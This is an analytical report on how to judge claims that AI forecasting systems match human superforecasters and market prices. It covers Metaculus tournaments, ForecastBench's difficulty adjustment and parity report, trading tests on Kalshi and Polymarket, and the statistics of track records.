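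A buyer can copy the method, though, by asking several systems and taking the median. Four bots did at least as well as ten in Metaculus' analysis, and four answers at FutureSearch's price of $8 each would cost about $32. Adding more bots doesn't always help. The median of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 because the weaker bots lowered it.

The bots in the team also differ from the chatbots that most people use. A simple Metaculus bot with one prompt won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025. Wilson and Bash concluded afterwards that the underlying model mattered most and that extra prompting and infrastructure brought only marginal gains. But in spring 2026 the best of these simple bots came 18th, and no other finished in the top 20. Alexander estimated in November that general models were about six months behind the specialised systems. A near-tie between the Pros and the best specialised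 bots therefore doesn't show that someone typing a question into ChatGPT would get an equally good forecast.

A company could still test its own bot against the Pros, since Metaculus has every bot's forecasts on the Pros' questions. If the bot's forecasts stayed as close to the Pros' as the spring team's did, and it were really as accurate as the Pros, it would take about 110 questions, or little more than one season, to show that it was within five points of them. If its scores varied as much as pgodzinai's did in 2024, at about 49 points a question, it would take more than 800 questions, or nearly three years. The company would have to leave the bot unchanged throughout the test, but Metaculus lets developers change their bots mid-season, so a bot may finish a season under the same name but on a different model.

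## Comparison with superforecasters on ForecastBench

The superforecasters on ForecastBench answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the AI systems now ranked against them have answered only later ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that the two sides have no questions in common. The ranking therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each side's questions were. Metaculus, by contrast, gives its bots and its Pro Forecasters the same questions at about the same time.

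### What the benchmark asks

Every other Sunday, the institute publishes 500 questions, and AI teams have 24 hours to answer them. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public data. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over 30 days at the end of 2025 than in an average 30-day period of the preceding year. Others concern share prices, inflation and swimming records. Teams give up to eight probabilities for each dataset question, for dates from one week to ten years ahead.

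The other half are market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The institute takes them from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Each question needs a single forecast. The overall score weights the two halves equally.

ForecastBench counts a missing answer as a 50% forecast, so leaving questions blank worsens a system's score. Market prices have an average Brier score of about 0.08. A system that matched them but skipped 5% of the market questions, the most the rules allow, would worsen its average by about 0.009. The original rules instead filled a missing market answer with the crowd's forecast, so an entrant could have copied the market by submitting nothing.

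### The round in July 2024

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the only round that superforecasters have answered. The institute recruited 39 of them for nine days and gave each 20 questions from a set of 200. About halfway through, it let them read one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss the questions and answer extra ones. Each question got at least three forecasts and eight on average, and the median became the superforecasters' official answer. The institute also surveyed 500 members of the public.

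The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both gaps were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Claude was given the market prices, and the best model without them scored 0.136. Many market questions were still open, so the researchers scored forecasts on them against the crowd's latest forecast.

The comparison with superforecasters was direct because everyone answered the same 200 questions. A developer can still run a new system on those questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its system's performance on such a test was indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. But a test run now is a backtest rather than a live test, so the outcomes may leak to the system.

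### Adjusting for difficulty

To compare forecasters who answered different questions, ForecastBench treats each score on a dataset question as a forecaster effect plus a question effect, plus noise. Statisticians call this a two-way fixed effects model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the resulting adjustment for question i:

adjusted score = Brier score − γᵢ + γ̄

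Here γᵢ is the estimated difficulty of the question, and γ̄ is the average difficulty of all questions. A poor score on a hard question therefore counts less against a forecaster than the same score on an easy one.

The estimate of γᵢ relies on models that answered both early and late questions. Here is an example with invented Brier scores.

| Forecaster | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
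| Superforecasters | 0.10 | none answered |
| Older model | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| New model | none answered | 0.15 |

The older model scored 0.04 worse on the 2026 questions than on the 2024 questions. If its skill hasn't changed, the 2026 questions are 0.04 harder, so the new model's 0.15 on them is equivalent to 0.11 on the 2024 questions. The new model would then be 0.01 behind the superforecasters instead of 0.05.

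But an older model also gets worse because its knowledge goes out of date, so attributing its whole decline to harder questions makes newer systems look better than they are. If outdated knowledge explains half of the decline, the 2026 questions are only 0.02 harder, and the new model is actually 0.03 behind.

ForecastBench limits this bias by dropping a model from the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past its training cutoff, so no model from July 2024 can link the superforecasters directly to the systems of 2026. The comparison must go through a series of models, each overlapping with the next, and errors can accumulate. If each of four links had a bias of 0.005 in the same direction, the total would be 0.02, which was the whole gap between the superforecasters and the best model when Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger introduced the method in *How well can large language models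 predict the future?* in October 2025. They warn that confidence in the ranking falls as forecasters share fewer questions.

The difficulty of a market question, γᵢ, is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due, so calculating it doesn't require a chain of models. If the price was 70% and the event happened, γᵢ is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has a Brier score of 0.04, which beats the price by 0.05. This method assumes that prices are as accurate now as they were in 2024. If they have improved, perhaps because more traders use AI, a given lead over the price takes more skill today, and the ranking understates the skill of newer systems.

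Dominus reports that in the institute's own simulations, the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had benefited from their mix of market questions, since most forecasters come closer to the market, or beat it, when the price is near 50%. Correcting for the mix improved their score by only 0.0006.

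### A score that fell by itself

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown the Brier Index, which is

100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score).

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed a new scale in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because few people can tell whether a Brier score of 0.086 is good. That score becomes 70.6 on their scale.

After a reader questioned the claim that the index was strictly proper, the Forecasting Research Institute withdrew it. On a single question about an event with a 70% chance, the honest forecast of 70% scores 58 index points on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 70. The flaw has almost no effect on the leaderboard, because the square root is taken only after averaging hundreds of scores, and the entrants rank in the same order as they do with Brier scores.

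Scores from different dates are harder to compare. The superforecasters' adjusted Brier score rose from 0.081 in October 2025 to 0.086 in March 2026, although they had made no new forecasts. Their index on market questions then fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months. Dominus traced the fall to γ̄, the average difficulty that the formula adds back.

| Market questions | April 9, 2026 | August 10, 2026 |
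|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' Brier score minus the market's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty of all market questions (γ̄) | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted Brier score | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The first row comes from the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions, on which they averaged 0.0830 and the market averaged 0.1003. The value in the second row rose by 37% because the newly resolved questions were harder for the market. All entrants' scores include the same γ̄ on any given day, so the change doesn't affect their ranking.

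The value of γ̄ affects how large the gaps look. In April, the superforecasters led the best AI entrant by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* converted those figures back to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. With August's γ̄, the same two records would give 0.060 and 0.079, making the AI's error 33% larger.

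The drift also hid most of AI systems' progress. The best AI score on market questions rose only from 75.8 in April to 76.6 in August, but measured against the market price, the improvement was about 0.024 in Brier score. That is more than the 0.016 a year that Bastani and colleagues had estimated from earlier models. Some of that improvement may be luck, because each figure is the score of whichever entrant led at the time.

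### How long new entrants wait

A new system appears on a preliminary leaderboard once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after it submits forecasts. It reaches the main leaderboard, which includes market questions, after 50 days.

The institute chose 50 days based on an analysis of how much early rankings change as more questions resolve. According to Dominus, the correlation for market questions levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9, and at 50 days about 70% of entrants in the top quarter stay there. So even on the main leaderboard, a newcomer in the top quarter has roughly a 30% chance of dropping out of it.

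The preliminary ranking is based on much less evidence than 225 questions might suggest, because only the one-week forecasts can have resolved after ten days. For a new system with a single round of forecasts, nearly all the results depend on the same week of news and prices. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind systems were ahead of the superforecasters on that leaderboard. By April 13, three of them had fallen behind.

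In July, 17 submissions were ahead of the superforecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute expected many of them to stay ahead on dataset questions. Luck is a less likely explanation for 17 submissions than for four. But systems that entered in the same few rounds answered the same questions, so an unusual month in the markets could have improved many of their scores at once.

### The parity report of July 2026

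The institute announced in July that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. For each system, it tested the hypothesis that the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for a system from the start-up Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

Judging by these p-values, Cassi's system was about a quarter of a standard error behind the superforecasters, and the other three were about one standard error behind. If a system's true accuracy were one standard error worse than the superforecasters', a one-sided test at the 5% level would miss the difference about three-quarters of the time. The institute hadn't announced an equivalence margin, so "parity" means only that the difference wasn't statistically significant.

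Cassi's system generates sub-questions, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model turn them into a final answer. It passed the superforecasters on market questions on June 29. The entry's name includes the date May 10, exactly 50 days earlier, so it was apparently ahead of them from its first day on the main leaderboard. It was still ahead on August 10, so the June result is unlikely to have been just a one-day fluctuation on a leaderboard that changes daily.

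The lead is nevertheless small compared with the uncertainty. Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.0220 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173, a difference of 0.0047. Dominus's confidence intervals for the two figures imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that difference, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour. The true gap would have to be about 0.035, more than three times the penalty for a ten-point error, for this comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

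Cassi's lead may also be partly due to the number of competitors. One superforecaster in the institute's survey of experts warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." If ten entries were equally good, and their scores had independent errors with the same standard error as Cassi's, the top scorer would look about 0.014 better than it really was, which is three times Cassi's lead.

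Even so, AI systems caught up sooner than most people expected. When the institute relaunched the benchmark, its trend line pointed to parity in November 2026. When it recalculated in March, the date moved to May 2027. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that, in the same survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Those forecasts were for AI to do better than parity, though, and the institute says its results are more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

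### An old and small human record

By August 2026, the superforecasters had 521 resolved dataset forecasts and 57 resolved market questions. Because the two sets have equal weight, each market question counts about nine times as much as a dataset forecast. Suppose the market probability on one question was 80% and the superforecasters' forecast was 90%. They would beat the market by 0.03 if the event happened and lose to it by 0.17 if it didn't. Averaged over 57 questions, the 0.20 difference between those results comes to 0.0035, three quarters of Cassi's lead.

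The 521 dataset forecasts are also not fully independent, because they come from only 110 questions (the full 200 minus 90 market questions), each with about five resolved dates. If the scores for different dates of the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the 521 forecasts provide about as much information as 250 independent ones. No more of the forecasts will resolve until July 2027, three years after they were made.

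AI developers can't eliminate the uncertainty in this comparison by answering more questions. Even if Cassi's market score had no uncertainty, the superforecasters' standard error of about 0.009 would keep the smallest detectable gap near 0.024. That gap will fall to about 0.019 if all 90 of the superforecasters' market questions eventually resolve.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, made the best-known criticism of the parity report. It mainly objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from a single round in July 2024. The institute acknowledges this in its own caveats and adds that the extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable over time. The report therefore compares AI systems of 2026 with superforecasters of 2024. Superforecasters may have improved since then, especially if they now use AI for research.

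Good Judgment also objects to the conditions the ForecastBench superforecasters worked under. Its own smallest standard order puts at least 16 superforecasters on each question, and they can update their forecasts as news arrives. ForecastBench had an average of eight per question and little updating. In April, Good Judgment wrote that the ForecastBench superforecasters did not work in teams. They could, however, read and discuss one another's forecasts in the second half of the nine days, though this was much looser than a standing team.

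Not updating their forecasts may have hurt the superforecasters more than not working in teams. Dominus found that market prices improved by 0.0076 in Brier score over the ten days before forecasts were due, which is more than Cassi's lead of 0.0047. A superforecaster who answered at the start of the nine days and never returned missed much of the news behind that improvement, whereas an AI system can search the web on the final day.

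A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the benchmark compares one AI system with the median of several superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than the typical person in the group. The objection is fair for a single chatbot, but it applies less to the leading entrants, because Cassi's system combines several models and xAI averaged eight forecasts.

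The dispute over the questions is harder to settle. The institute regards market questions as the better test of human-like skill because many require judgement about unusual events. Good Judgment replied that the institute's examples included whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which anyone can approach with climate data. It also pointed out that developers can now study the dataset templates and tune their systems to them, while the superforecasters first saw them in 2024. Such tuning can make a system better at questions about share prices and riots without helping it with a company's question about a coming merger.

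Good Judgment says that language models haven't matched its superforecasters in its client work, but that the sample is small. In July it also cited Metaculus's finding that the Pro Forecasters had beaten the bots by a large margin. The two comparisons from 2026 no longer support that argument, because the teams were almost level. These comparisons are probably the best reason to take the ForecastBench result seriously, because they don't depend on an old human score or a difficulty adjustment.

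### The next round and the standings

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values. It had apparently published no results from that round by early December. On November 19, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander still cited the July report as evidence that AI had caught up.

In *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, the AI company Lightning Rod described the superforecasters' lead on the July 6 leaderboard as beginning to close. On August 10, Cassi's system led the superforecasters by 76.6 to 75.6 on market questions.

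In a new round, superforecasters and current AI systems would answer the same questions, so they could be compared directly instead of through a chain of older models. Good Judgment worries that a new round will only "reset the clock", because AI systems will keep changing after the superforecasters have finished. It would prefer a continuous contest with regular updates and questions from real decision-makers.

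The small number of questions is as much of a problem as the comparison's age. For two equally good forecasters, it would take about 360 resolved market questions to have an 80% chance of showing that their scores are within 0.01 of each other. This assumes that their scores differ from question to question about as much as the superforecasters' and the market's did in 2024. The 2024 round included 90 market questions, and only 57 had resolved after two years.

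## Comparison with market prices and trading profits

Superforecasters and AI systems could both see a market price for each ForecastBench market question before answering it. This price, called the freeze value, is ten days old by the time forecasts are due, but an entrant can still get a respectable score just by repeating it.

### Why a price is hard to beat

Anyone who spots a mistake in a market price can make money by trading against it, which pushes the price towards the right value. In a working paper described by Fortune (2026), Kalshi's errors in forecasting inflation and unemployment were almost the same as those of the Bloomberg consensus. Some traders may even know the outcome in advance. In January 2026 an anonymous Polymarket trader made $400,000 betting on the downfall of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, which raised concerns about insider trading.

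Even a perfect forecaster can't beat a good price by much, because the expected lead in Brier score is never larger than the price's squared error. If prices are typically five percentage points off, a perfect forecaster leads by 0.0025, and detecting that lead takes about 3,100 questions on events with even odds. The possible lead is even smaller when an outcome is nearly settled, and Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%.

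Prices may also be improving. Chernikova (2026) reports in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* that hedge funds are now testing models on Kalshi. But an economist in the same article says that parlays (single bets on several events at once) appear to drive most of the growth. More parlays don't necessarily make the price of any one event more accurate.

### What repeating the price scores

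In August 2026 the market price on the day forecasts were due had an average Brier score of 0.0769 on ForecastBench, which converts to a Brier Index of 72.26. The price that entrants saw was ten days older and worse by 0.0076, so repeating it would score

100 × (1 − √0.0845) = 70.93.

Dominus calls this the copier line.

| Forecaster, market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
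| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeats the price shown | 70.93 |
| Repeats the price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The institute runs the baseline models, which lack the other entrants' tools and scaffolds, on the same questions with and without the market price. Providing the price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs, by a median of 15.66 points. The models would still have scored better by submitting the price unchanged.

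Some models' forecasts closely match market prices. ForecastBench's managers, whom Good Judgment quotes, found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Among the 30 highest-ranked entries in August, one anonymous system was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of its forecasts. Such close matches don't prove copying, because independent forecasters will also agree with the market when an outcome is nearly certain. The superforecasters used the prices too, and one wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right.

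A tie with the market is weak evidence of independent skill. The AI in the Financial Times's test on US interest-rate decisions tied with the market, but copying market-based forecasts would have produced the same result.

### Testing 527 entries against the market

Dominus compared entrants with the market using 423,396 forecasts on resolved questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 of the 527 entries with at least 50 such questions were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better.

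Without the correction, two entries were significantly better than the market. Cassi's system led by 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403, p = 0.004) and the superforecasters by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354, p = 0.017). But about 90 of the 527 entries had scores consistent with equalling the market, and luck alone would put about two of those significantly ahead.

Dominus does not correct the two results for multiple testing because other people had singled out both entrants beforehand. That argument fits the superforecasters better than Cassi's system. If these were the only two tests, both results would still pass the strict Bonferroni threshold of 2.5%.

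The size of Cassi's lead is another reason for caution. Since a lead can't exceed the price's squared error, a true lead of 0.022 would mean prices were typically at least 15 percentage points off. Errors that large are possible on ForecastBench, whose "markets" include Manifold, where people bet play money, and Metaculus, where nobody trades. Still, some of the lead is probably luck. A true lead of 0.0055, the bottom of the interval, would require typical errors of only about seven points.

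### Which day's price

The 527 tests are stricter than they may seem because they compare entries with the market price on the due date, which was not in the question set. An entry that repeated the price it was shown would score about 0.0076 worse than the due-date price, and over thousands of questions it could count as significantly worse than the market.

The copier line is easier to beat. On the August leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than the price shown, and 239 scored no better than the due-date price. The 35 entries in between beat the price shown but not the due-date price. Their forecasts may have come from good research during the ten days between the two prices, or from looking up the latest price and submitting it. It is impossible to tell which from the scores.

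A developer can exploit this gap by comparing today's forecast with last week's price. The system will then appear to beat the market by an amount unrelated to its judgement. The fair reference is the last price available before the system submitted its forecast, so a tester has to save both the forecast and the price with timestamps.

The choice of exchange also matters, because a system could easily beat the market on one exchange and lose to it on another. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates what hypothetical traders would have earned on American election contracts. Someone who believed Polymarket's prices and traded against Kalshi's would have made 73 cents per dollar on the national presidential contests. In the governor races, the reverse strategy would have made 23 cents per dollar.

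Forecasts built from opinion polls did poorly by this test. None would have made money against Kalshi in any group of presidential contests. In the Senate races, The Economist's model would have lost 7 cents per dollar and FiveThirtyEight's would have gained 5 cents. FiveThirtyEight also had a better Brier score than Kalshi on control of the House, 0.233 to 0.264, over 21 days of forecasts. But all 21 forecasts were about one contract with one outcome, so the better score is very weak evidence of skill.

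### Trading with real money

In the clearest live test of AI traders, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each started with $10,000 and traded on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every model lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

These were general models with basic search and note-taking tools, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The losses also reflect trading costs as well as bad forecasts. On these exchanges, the gap between the buying and selling price is often 2 to 5 cents, so a model that buys at 50 cents and can immediately sell for only 48 has lost 4%.

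The same models lost only 1.1% on average over four weeks on Polymarket, where they could choose their own markets. One of the six made no trades. Grok 4.20 made 18 trades and won 71.4% of its settled positions but lost 1.85%, while GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% and lost just 0.09%. The share of winning bets is a poor guide to profit, because a contract bought at 90 cents wins often but earns only 10 cents when it does.

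The researchers also tested four newer models for three days with simulated money. Simulated orders always go through, whereas real orders often went unfilled because nobody would sell at the offered price. The study's best result, a 6.02% gain by Gemini 3.1 Pro, came from this easier test.

### Profit without accuracy

*Prediction Arena* assumes that profitable trading requires accurate prediction. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, show that the connection is looser than that. (Kagan works for Kalshi's research arm.)

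Call the price q, the forecast r and the outcome X. Suppose a trader buys 2(r − q) contracts, or bets the other way when r is below q. Ignoring costs, the profit is

2(r − q)(X − q) = [(q − X)² − (r − X)²] + (r − q)².

The term in square brackets is the forecaster's lead over the market price in Brier score. The last term is the squared difference between the forecast and the price, which is never negative. A trader can therefore make money with a worse Brier score than the market's if that difference is large enough.

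For example, suppose a contract costs 50 cents, the event has a 60% chance, and the forecast is 90%. On average, the forecast's Brier score is 0.08 worse than the price's, but the trader buys 0.8 contracts for 40 cents and makes 8 cents, a return of 20%. The trade is profitable because the forecast, though far too high, is above the price, as is the true probability. Gu and colleagues found a few AI forecasters in their data that profited in this way.

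Accurate forecasters can lose money. Gu and colleagues describe earlier leaderboards on which every AI agent lost money, although several had forecast more accurately than the market. Agents may bet on the wrong markets, stake too much, or push the price up as they buy. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecaster the same and changed only the rules for choosing and sizing bets, and the simulated results improved materially. The sample was modest, but the improvement illustrates why a profit or loss can't be attributed to the forecasts alone.

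### How a Kelly bettor's money grows

For a trader who follows the Kelly rule and has no costs, profit depends only on how far the forecaster's log score exceeds the market's. If the forecast r is above the price q, the trader stakes a fraction (r − q)/(1 − q) of the bank. The bet multiplies the bank by r/q if the event happens and by (1 − r)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. The logarithm of either factor is the forecaster's log score minus the market's.

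The table shows how many bets it takes on average to turn $35 into $2 million, a total lead of about 11 log points. The figures are for a trader who knows the true probability and makes the bets one after another, always at a price of 50 cents. The last column adds 2 cents to the price of each contract for fees and the gap between buying and selling prices.

| True chance | Stake, as a share of the bank | Bets needed, no costs | Bets needed, 2 cents in costs |
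|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 2,190 | 6,060 |
| 60% | 20% | 540 | 850 |
| 70% | 40% | 130 | 160 |

With costs, the ideal stakes are slightly smaller than those in the table. Over seven months, 540 bets is about two and a half a day. Costs matter most for the small edge, because 2 cents is a large part of a 5-cent advantage.

MacKay warns that the Kelly rule is dangerous for anyone who overestimates their edge. The forecaster who said 90% when the true chance was 60% would stake 80% of the bank each time. The bank would shrink by about a quarter per bet in the long run, although the same forecasts make money with small fixed stakes. Many bettors therefore stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, and for this forecaster the ideal fraction would be a quarter.

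### How long a profitable record has to be

Investors usually judge a record by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. This is the same kind of ratio as Δ/s in the sample-size formula for Brier scores. Borrowing to double every bet doubles both the average excess return and the standard deviation, so the Sharpe ratio stays the same (apart from the cost of borrowing). A claimed return of 25% is therefore much less informative if we don't know how much the trader borrowed.

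The finance researchers David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado derived a minimum track record length, the number of returns needed before a given Sharpe ratio excludes zero skill. At the one-sided 5% level it is

1 + [1 − aS + (k − 1)S²/4] × (1.645/S)²,

where S is the observed Sharpe ratio per month, found by dividing the annual ratio by √12. The skewness, a, is negative when the extreme months tend to be losses. The kurtosis, k, is higher when extreme months are more common. Normally distributed returns have an a of 0 and a k of 3.

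An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 is a monthly ratio of 0.289, so a trader with normal returns needs

1 + 1.042 × (1.645/0.289)² ≈ 35 months.

The next table also covers a trader with many small gains and occasional large losses (a of −2 and k of 10). Someone who keeps buying contracts at 95 cents can have a record like this.

| Annual Sharpe ratio | Normal returns | Occasional large losses | Normal returns, 80% power |
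|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 months | 59 months | 79 months |
| 2 | 11 months | 25 months | 23 months |
| 3.1 | 6 months | 17 months | 12 months |

The periods in the last column are longer because a trader whose true ratio is 1 will have an observed ratio below 1 about half the time. After 35 months, the test would therefore miss that trader's skill in about half of cases.

Using daily returns shortens the wait only slightly, from 35 months to about 33, because the uncertainty in an average return depends mainly on how much time the record covers.

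Gu and colleagues also traded real money on Kalshi with an AI forecaster for a month and called the results very encouraging. A one-month record of daily returns can exclude zero skill only if the annual Sharpe ratio is about 6 or higher. The experiment's stated purpose was to show that their betting method works with real fees and limited supply, and it is better evidence for that than for continued profits.

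### The $35 that became $2 million

Agarwal (2026), in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, names the founder as Theo Summer of Preseen and gives the final sum as roughly $1.9 million. Agarwal announced the investment in Preseen and so has a stake in its reputation. Neither Agarwal nor Alexander, who heard the story from the founder, lists the trades, bet sizes or fees, or names an auditor.

According to Agarwal, Summer made the money "before any of this was a company". Summer's record should therefore be compared with those of everyone who was trading on Kalshi, not only those of AI start-up founders. The Business Index's *A Handful of Gen Z Traders Are Winning Big on Kalshi* (2026) reports that more than 70% of Kalshi traders lost money over six months.

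The number of bets would help to rule out luck. At fair prices, an unskilled trader would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of such a gain. If the trader staked a fifth of the bank 540 times and paid 52 cents for each contract worth 50 cents, the overpayment would reduce the expected final bank by about 98.5%, and the chance would fall below 1 in 3 million. If the gain came from a few long shots instead, costs would be far lower and luck would remain a more plausible explanation.

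Thin markets limit how well the gain predicts future profits. Growing from $35 to $35,000 accounts for 63% of the 11 log points, and a trader can do most of that with small bets, but large bets are much harder to place. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a simulated $100,000 portfolio that used real Kalshi offers on February 26, 2026. The plan was to put $4,167 into each of 24 markets, but only eight had enough contracts on sale at acceptable prices. The forecast differed most from the market price on how many rockets SpaceX would launch that month, at 45% against 6 cents, but the portfolio could invest only $60 in that market.

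That simulation also had fewer independent bets than its 24 positions suggest. Four of them, with 31% of the money invested, depended on whether Jasmine Crockett would win the Democratic primary for a Senate seat in Texas. FutureSearch had also excluded sports, cryptocurrencies and questions where insiders probably knew the answer. Those exclusions are sensible for a trader, but they mean a profit would show only that the system could beat prices in the remaining markets.

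An account statement from Kalshi would resolve most of the questions about Summer's record, because it would show each bet, the fees and any deposits beyond the first $35. For now, Preseen's tournament results are better evidence of its forecasting skill, because Metaculus kept the scores. Preseen's bot finished first of 164 in the autumn 2025 bot tournament.

### The stock-market portfolio

The founder who told Alexander about beating the stock market by 25% was apparently describing FutureSearch's portfolio. FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* reports a similar figure, 21% a year above what the market's movements would explain, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.1. It also says this was a paper portfolio, with no money invested.

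FutureSearch forecast the finances of every company in the S&P 500 on August 5, 2025. On paper, it bought the shares that looked most undervalued and bet against the most overvalued, balancing the two sides within each industry. The results run to May 2026, about nine months. If returns are normally distributed, a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 needs a record of at least six months, so these results are evidence against pure luck. But the 95% interval for the true ratio, based on nine monthly returns, is about 0.3 to 5.9, a range that includes both mediocre and extraordinary funds.

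Trading costs matter less here than on Kalshi because shares in large companies are easy to trade. A more serious problem is that all the bets began on the same day and favoured shares that looked cheap. If cheap shares in general did well over those nine months, the portfolio would have gained even if the AI's forecasts for individual companies were poor, and balancing the industries doesn't remove this risk.

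FutureSearch names no outside auditor, but it says it has put the forecasts and the portfolio's performance online. Anyone can check the forecasts against public share prices if they can confirm when FutureSearch made them. As with Preseen, the company's tournament results are easier to verify. FutureSearch lists its bot as second in Metaculus's summer 2026 bot tournament, 20 points behind the winner's 5,803. In November, its best entry on ForecastBench ranked 19th of 506.

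## Whether past accuracy carries over to new models and new questions

A buyer cares more about the accuracy of the next few hundred forecasts from FutureSearch's bot than about where it ranked last summer. Part of any lead comes from luck, which won't repeat, and the company may replace the model soon after the buyer signs.

### How much of a lead should last

Suppose the entrants' true average scores have a standard deviation of τ, and luck gives each entrant's score on a single question a standard deviation of σ. After n questions, the averages on the leaderboard have a variance of τ² + σ²/n. The share of this variance that comes from skill is

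τ²/(τ² + σ²/n) = n/(n + σ²/τ²).

If skill and luck both follow bell curves, the same fraction is the best estimate of how much of an entrant's lead over the average will last. Statisticians use the term "shrinkage" for multiplying the lead by this fraction. The table uses a σ of 32 points, roughly the spread in Metaculus's summer comparison of bots and professionals.

| Questions | Share that lasts if τ = 2 | If τ = 5 | If τ = 10 |
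|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 55% | 83% |
| 100 | 28% | 71% | 91% |
| 300 | 54% | 88% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 96% | 99% |

An entrant who leads the average by 10 points after 100 questions should keep about 7 points of that lead if τ, the spread of skill among entrants, is 5, but fewer than 3 if τ is 2. A high score therefore probably reflects skill when the field includes many weak bots, but is mostly luck when the entrants are nearly equal.

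A reader can estimate τ² from a leaderboard by subtracting the typical squared standard error from the variance of the average scores. For the top ten bots of spring 2026, this leaves nothing, so the best guess for GreeneiBot2's next season is close to the ten bots' average of 15.9 points rather than its own 18.9.

The formula assumes that skill stays the same and that the new questions resemble the old ones. Both assumptions are easier to defend for people than for AI systems.

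### What happened to good human forecasters

If skill is stable, the share in the table is also the correlation to expect between two records of n questions each. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects such correlations. In the Good Judgment Project, which asked more than 100 questions a season, forecasters' accuracy rankings correlated at 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. So forecasters kept roughly two fifths of their lead from one season to the next. For 300 questions a season, the formula gives about two thirds, although this is approximate because forecasters skipped questions and the correlations are between ranks.

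In a later tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the correlation between forecasters' accuracy on separate sets of questions was 0.36 for 326 volunteers and 0.54 for 547 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The second group may have varied more in skill, which would make τ larger.

Trading profits were less consistent over time than accuracy. In the Good Judgment Project's prediction markets, rankings by earnings correlated at only 0.25 and 0.18 from one season to the next. A trading record like the one behind Preseen's $2 million is therefore probably a weaker predictor of future performance than a tournament record of the same length.

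Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of the project's participants made about 199 events, and found that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over the two years. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters kept their high accuracy two years in a row, although the researchers had expected some of them to fall back towards the average.

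But the project had also changed how they worked. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* says that the project put the top 2% into their own teams, whose members shared news and questioned one another more than other groups did. Better teamwork may have made up for their fading luck. The result is good evidence that elite teams stay accurate, but weaker evidence that their members would have stayed as accurate alone.

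*Superforecasting reality check* (Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues, 2020) describes a much smaller experiment, which tested whether an ordinary organisation could find its own superforecasters in nine months. It started with 314 people, of whom 195 answered enough of the 14 questions. To qualify, a participant had to rank in the top 2% on at least five of the first six questions and at least six of the last eight. Three people met the first requirement, and two of them also met the second.

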